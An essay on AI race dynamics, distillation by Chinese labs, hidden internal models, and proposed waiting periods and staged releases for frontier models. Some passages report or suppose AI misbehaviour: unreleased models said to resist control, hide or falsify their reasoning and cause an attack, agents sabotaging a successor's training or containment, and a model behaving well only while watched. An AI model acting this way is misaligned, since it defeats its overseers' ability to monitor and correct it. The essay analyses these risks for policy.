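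On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They accuse Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026, when GPT-5.5 was only a few months old. They also point out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on collecting data this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

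A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because if distillation explains most of the progress, American restrictions on chip exports look more effective and Chinese engineers deserve less credit.

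Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. Sokhansanj also cites Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distill one another's models. If so, distillation alone cannot explain why some companies catch up faster than others.

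The comparison with DeepSeek is weaker than it looks. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and the US agencies accuse DeepSeek of also distilling Gemini, GPT and Grok models. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can be more useful than millions of routine ones. But Sokhansanj is right that the public evidence shows how much some companies took, not how much it helped them. Researchers could learn more by checking whether rivals take longer to match models open only to a few partners than models anyone can use.

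Distillation is better for narrowing a lead than for overtaking the leader. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to AsiaOne, and the researchers in Shanghai warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

A leader can also release its models and make them harder to copy. Anthropic is building systems to recognize suspicious patterns of use, and it shares information about them with other developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects distilled models to have trouble keeping up as such defenses improve. The September advisory suggests that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers without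 knowing it.

### When a company would choose to pause

If a company would lose its lead by pausing, it may never pause voluntarily. Researchers have used theoretical models of AI races to study when it would. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. In this model, a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

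*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. A team that knows a rival is only slightly ahead can see that skipping a few safety precautions might be enough to win. By this reasoning, public releases could make a race more dangerous, because they show every developer where it stands.

In that model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full-speed racing. Safety research advances at a fixed pace that is slower than racing. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens.

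Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. There are three cases:

| Risk of disaster | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Low | Both firms race |
| Intermediate | Both race, or both follow a plan of pacing |
| High | The firms follow the plan of pacing, and racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader deliberately lets its lead shrink because going further would endanger its own profits. If the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety, both pause.

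Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each firm's profits grow by 4% a month if both race, and that safety advances at half the speed of racing. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, keeping pace with safety cuts their profit growth to 2% a month. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing must carry a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 2% a month, or about 21% a year, before the firms are better off slowing down together. Companies that count only their own losses may therefore keep racing at a level of risk that most other people would find unacceptable. They would slow down at a lower level of risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

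In the intermediate case, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a believable promise to slow down could change it. This gives some practical importance to the statements made in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. If companies believe the risk is low, however, these statements should change nothing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

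Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms whose progress stays hidden until they release it. The longer progress stays hidden, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices and responds, so breaking a mutual pause becomes more tempting. Contrary to *Racing to the precipice*, more information makes this race safer, because the firms can respond to what they see. Real developers can respond too, so this model seems closer to AI development. It implies that frequent releases are safer, as long as the public models are close to the companies' best internal ones.

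Gan's model estimates how much difference a binding agreement could make. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. If three developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that sets the research share at the level best for the three together, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

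The 18 months and the 75% come from the scenario, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the companies chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore assumes a fast race rather than predicting one. It is more useful for explaining what keeps the race going. If Gan removes the contest for first place but leaves each company bearing only part of the danger it creates, more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. The contest accounts for less of the difference if Gan removes the two causes in the opposite order, and its average share across both orders is 65%. In a scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, that average is 44%.

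A single company that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan also examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

Gan's model also suggests that releases that help rivals could slow a race. If every developer published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so companies would have less reason to hurry and would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real releases are far from this ideal, since they come late, leave much of the research private and also reach foreign competitors. Partial disclosure could even make a race worse by keeping more companies close enough to hope for first place.

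### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did.

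The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they were tied. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk and kept what they had earned in each round.

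These are the average earnings, calculated from the rules, of players who never change their choice:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

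At the two higher levels of risk, players do best by matching a rival who always makes the same choice, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case. But a player can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the prize with a 10% chance of losing everything, and earns about 99 points on average. Players are therefore strongly tempted to take a small lead even when the maximum risk is high.

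Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum risk would make people choose Safe more often, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), so a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 65% chance.

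The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with odds about 1.3 times as high (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048), which would raise an even chance to about 57%. One step is a fairly large gap in this game, since it takes two rounds in which one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe. The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move.

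It also does not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. Their estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. People did respond to what their rivals had done, but the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the patterns.

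Unlike these players, AI companies also answer to boards, investors and regulators, have reputations to protect, and compete for years against several rivals whose progress they can only partly see. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who never took part. The experiment always included a rival, so it cannot show how people would behave without one. Replacing the human players with AI does not solve these problems. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and found that models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond quite differently to their rivals.

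The companies' own records would be better evidence. OpenAI's testing times had fallen by April 2025, as one would expect if competition shortens testing, but the company was also releasing models more often by then, which could have had the same effect. Comparing a developer's testing times for many models with its position relative to rivals at each release would help separate the two explanations.

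## Small public steps and large unreleased ones

Governments, customers and rivals can respond to a developer's progress only if they can see it. A developer that releases a slightly better model every six weeks appears to progress in small steps, but its staff may already be using a much stronger model.

### How the gap opens

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's best internal and public models start with the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every seven weeks, its best internal score rises by 4 points, but the developer releases a model that scores only 2 points higher than its last public one.

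| Releases so far | Internal gain | Public gain | Internal-external gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

After almost a year, customers have seen seven small releases that add up to the usual year's progress, while the company's unreleased models have improved twice as fast. A developer can hold back some of its capabilities by releasing an earlier version of its best model, training a smaller one, or adding guardrails, as Anthropic did to turn Claude Mythos 5 into Claude Fable 5.

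The gap can also grow without any plan to hold models back. If release always comes three months after training, the gap is 3.5 points when the developer gains 14 points a year and 7 points when it gains 28. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) and expects the delay to lengthen too. A public model needs misuse filters, legal work and training in tasks such as designing slides, none of which the company's own researchers need.

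### What a developer gains and loses by keeping a model inside

A company can use a model for its own research while selling it, so faster research is a reason to withhold the model mainly because doing so keeps it from rivals. In a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that before its general release, GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. He said it raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. He wrote this two days after the launch, when he had a product to promote. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work, a measure of how much they use AI rather than how much faster it makes them.

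Rivals can't distill the answers of a model that hasn't been released, and holding it back leaves more chips for research. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. It also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, and they don't separate released models from unreleased ones.

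Staff can also get more out of a model by running it for longer. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a customer on a $200 monthly plan could use in that time. A business that pays by the token could buy as many, so some of staff's advantage over subscribers comes from a larger budget rather than a better model.

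However, the developer loses sales by delaying releases. In the earlier example, where each month's progress adds $10 million to monthly revenue, releasing every improvement three months late costs $30 million a month. Patel thinks the leading companies will increasingly accept such losses because they expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. But Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, and a company with losses that large still needs customers or investors to pay for its research.

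The developer also learns less from an unreleased model. In 100,000 conversations a day, staff would encounter the one-in-a-million fault from the earlier example about once every ten days, while the public would encounter it about 100 times a day. Staff also use a model for a narrower range of tasks, and outside researchers can't examine it unless the company gives them access.

### What is known about the gap in 2026

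The Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates, speaking anonymously, said some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

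Some parts of the picture have much better support than others:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude | Public proof |
| An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems | Public manuscripts |
| OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases | OpenAI spokesperson |
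| Anthropic delayed training a model to improve security | Anthropic's chief executive and a spokesperson |
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Unnamed sources |
| The companies found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | Unnamed sources |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it | Unnamed sources |

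The proofs show that unreleased models can do remarkable mathematics. They are weaker evidence of a large overall gap between released and unreleased models, because a model can be much better at mathematics than at other work, and because the companies could give it expert guidance and a lot of computing power.

The two dozen unnamed sources are a small group compared with the staff of two large companies, some of them work elsewhere, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Talk of a model too powerful to release can also make a company look further ahead than it is. Still, the companies did not dispute the main concern in their replies. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which supports this point.

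None of these accounts gives the size of the gap. The analyst Dylan Patel claimed in August that it was widening, but outsiders could check that only with scores for internal models from at least two dates. One rough estimate comes from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 4 ECI points above OpenAI's best earlier model. The company's gap was probably about that large while only its staff had Astra.

Outsiders can learn more about an unreleased model when its developer gives selected users access. In late October, Artificial Analysis tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon during such a limited release and found that it scored nine points above the publicly available Gemini 4 Argon on the firm's own index, whose points don't convert into ECI points. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could look for security flaws before attackers had the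 model. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish. A few trusted testers can therefore document a dangerous ability without a public release, though they will miss much of what millions of users would find.

### Amodei's waiting period

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule for models that only insiders can use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

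Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. This already happens in a mild form when a model writes code for filtering training data. In the extreme form, each model would build the next without people taking part in the process or understanding it. Amodei does not think AI can do that yet, and wants to draw a workable line somewhere between the mild and extreme forms.

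The wait applies only to research on capabilities, so a developer could offer the model to customers from the first day. It would have a little more reason to do so, because the chips its researchers can't use with the new model could serve customers. But it could also leave the model unused for 60 days, then use it to help develop the next one and never release it.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness probably explains why Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it wants for everyone, since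 a company that waits alone gives up part of its lead.

Two groups have estimated how much time the waits would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of rapid AI progress, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. These are their estimates of how much later each milestone would arrive:

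| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Each wait sets research back by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model would again make research 25% faster, a 60-day wait sets it back 12 days, and ten such waits set it back 120 days.

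The two estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so each only weakly confirms the other. Lifland also assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027, an assumption he called generous. If the law exempts small updates, the delay could be much shorter. By the same modeling, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Six weeks may still matter a great deal to Anthropic's place in the race, even if the pause barely changes when anyone builds dangerous AI.

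Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement.

### Patel's amendment

On December 2, Patel proposed amending the waiting period so that a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been in public use for at least 90 days.

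Patel considers building the next model the most dangerous use of the current one. A group of AI agents working against the company could corrupt the next model's training data, or leave openings in the isolated computers meant to contain it. The next model would then have every dangerous ability of the current one and some new ones. If Patel is right, a developer should try a model on the less dangerous task of serving the public before letting it help build another.

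Patel then claims that before a company can trust a model with research, it must solve at least the problems it would have to solve before releasing the model publicly. For example, a monitor that can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon can't be relied on to catch agents sabotaging a data center. It would follow that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building the next one.

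This is the weakest step, because the people who use a public model differ from those who use one inside the company. Some members of the public will try thousands of prompts to get help with a weapon. The company's researchers are vetted employees, and the company can record everything they do. A model with no harmful aims of its own could still be easy for a determined stranger to misuse, so it might be safer inside the company than outside. The argument is much stronger if the company is withholding a model because it deceives its monitors, as Axios's sources described. The danger then comes mostly from the model itself, and giving it more access to the company's systems increases that danger.

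Patel also expects the gap to grow if nobody intervenes. Releasing a model takes money and effort, and companies may also fear the public's reaction when new models begin to replace workers. They could avoid that reaction by using the models only in their own research. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this forecast but too limited to confirm it.

Patel expects 90 days of public use to let users find alignment problems, show governments what is coming, and prevent any company from privately building up a long series of ever stronger models. AdamYedidia found the essay persuasive overall but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for research.

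If the public holds 100 million conversations a day with a model for 90 days and nobody encounters a particular fault, the fault almost certainly occurs less than once in three billion such conversations, provided people would have noticed it. But hardly any of those conversations give the model a chance to tamper with its successor, so they reveal little about whether it would. A model that recognizes when people are watching might also behave well until the 90 days are over.

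Under the amendment, a developer that releases a model every six weeks would have customers using versions two releases newer than the ones its researchers could use to improve AI. If a 30-day government review came before each release, researchers would wait 120 days for each new model, twice Amodei's lower figure.

### Misuse and copying

Patel would let companies take as long as they needed to build safeguards, such as filters and monitors, before releasing a model. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that while American companies waited. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Claude Mythos for its own research only after the public had been using Claude Fable.

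Those safeguards would make the public period less informative. If the public version refuses to do AI research, the company would learn from 90 days of use about faults that both versions share, such as a tendency to flatter users. It would learn almost nothing about how the unrestricted version behaves when it does AI research, which is the behavior that makes internal use so dangerous.

Refusing research requests would also not stop rivals from distilling a model's ordinary answers. A law could therefore help foreign developers, who could learn from an American model during the 90 days when its maker could not use it to build the next one. The help would be limited, since open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. But the American company would also progress more slowly, so a four-month lag would mean a smaller gap in capability.

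Embedded evaluators, another of Amodei's proposals, could provide some of the scrutiny without giving rivals anything to copy. They would have roughly the same access as employees and could watch a model do the research that worries Patel. But there would be few of them, and their reports might not show the public what a model can do as clearly as using it would.

### What counts as a new model

Both proposals need a rule for which models must wait. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the last may be much better than the first. If the waiting period starts with an early checkpoint, the company can finish it before the model becomes dangerous. If the period restarts whenever the weights change, even a small correction adds another 60 or 90 days.

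annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a detailed answer, written before Amodei's second essay. A family of models comes under the rule once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small updates count together. Models below some minimum level of capability are exempt.

To enforce the wait, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing any weight produces a different code. The auditor can later confirm that the developer is using the version it filed, and check the filing date, without seeing the weights. Staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing during the wait, which annawang would set at ten days at first and perhaps raise to 90. The developer may keep training the model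 in the meantime, because a rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early.

A hash can't reveal a checkpoint that the company never filed. Someone would still have to inspect the company's computers or its records of which models its researchers use. Deciding whether a model is "substantially more capable" also requires judgment, and the company has the most information and the strongest interest in the answer.

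Patel's version would also need to define public use. A developer could start the 90-day count by releasing a model at a price so high that hardly anyone bought it. According to Parekh, Claude Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Requiring a minimum number of users or conversations would make it harder to start the count this way.

### Giving defenders a head start

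There is a case for releasing a model in stages, instead of to everyone at once, if it is good at finding security flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) examines this case with a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release a new model to everyone, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker can get it, or keep it from both.

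The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit the same security flaws. In each weekly round, both can attempt one step, which may fail. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or wait for the patch and work backward from it. Once an exploit is ready, it does damage every week in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed the patch. Full installation takes nine weeks, which Landolt and colleagues based on an industry average of 63 days for fixing flaws.

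A better model raises the chance that each step succeeds. With Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker who has found a flaw has an estimated 14% chance per week of writing a working exploit. With Mythos Preview, the chance is 26%. The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so these estimates give rough times for each side to finish with a single flaw, leaving out attacks that start from the patch:

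| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both have Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model helps the attacker more, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes first on average.

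The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws at stake, the developer's best choice is a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's result by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on unpatched users. The delay penalty is 1.2 units, so the net gain is about 2.3. The attacker also attacks less often, in 27% of rounds instead of 34%.

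Landolt and colleagues then tested how much the answer depended on their estimates by drawing 150 random sets of abilities for each of four steps between models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws across the four steps, with the Mythos step highest. With one flaw instead of two, the typical head start for Mythos was 12 weeks.

The 80% to 95% measures how often the game gives the same answer when its inputs vary within the estimated range, not the probability that early access works in the real world. Landolt and colleagues got those estimates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and guessed the weekly chances of success. Because one model played all five, the experts may share the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Nobody outside a developer knows its cost of delay, so Landolt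 and colleagues picked a value from the range in which a limited head start had come out best in a test case, although for Mythos it stayed best at every cost they examined.

Mozilla's experience is more direct evidence. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla has skilled engineers and a browser that can update itself, while a hospital with old software might gain little from 24 weeks' notice.

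The game also has only one AI developer, whereas real attackers could use a rival's model. If open models continue to trail by four months, one about as good as Mythos Preview could be available to everyone well before 24 weeks had passed. The final weeks of a long head start would then protect no one, and the developer would still lose sales.

Early access for defenders also conflicts with Patel's amendment, which counts only public use. If a developer gave defenders 24 weeks of early access and then had to wait through 90 days of public use, it could not use the model to build a successor for about eight and a half months. If its models improved by 14 ECI points a year, its research would rely on models about 10 points behind its best. A law could count the defenders' weeks toward the 90 days, but access for a small group of security partners would not give governments and the public the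 early look at new models that Patel wants them to have.
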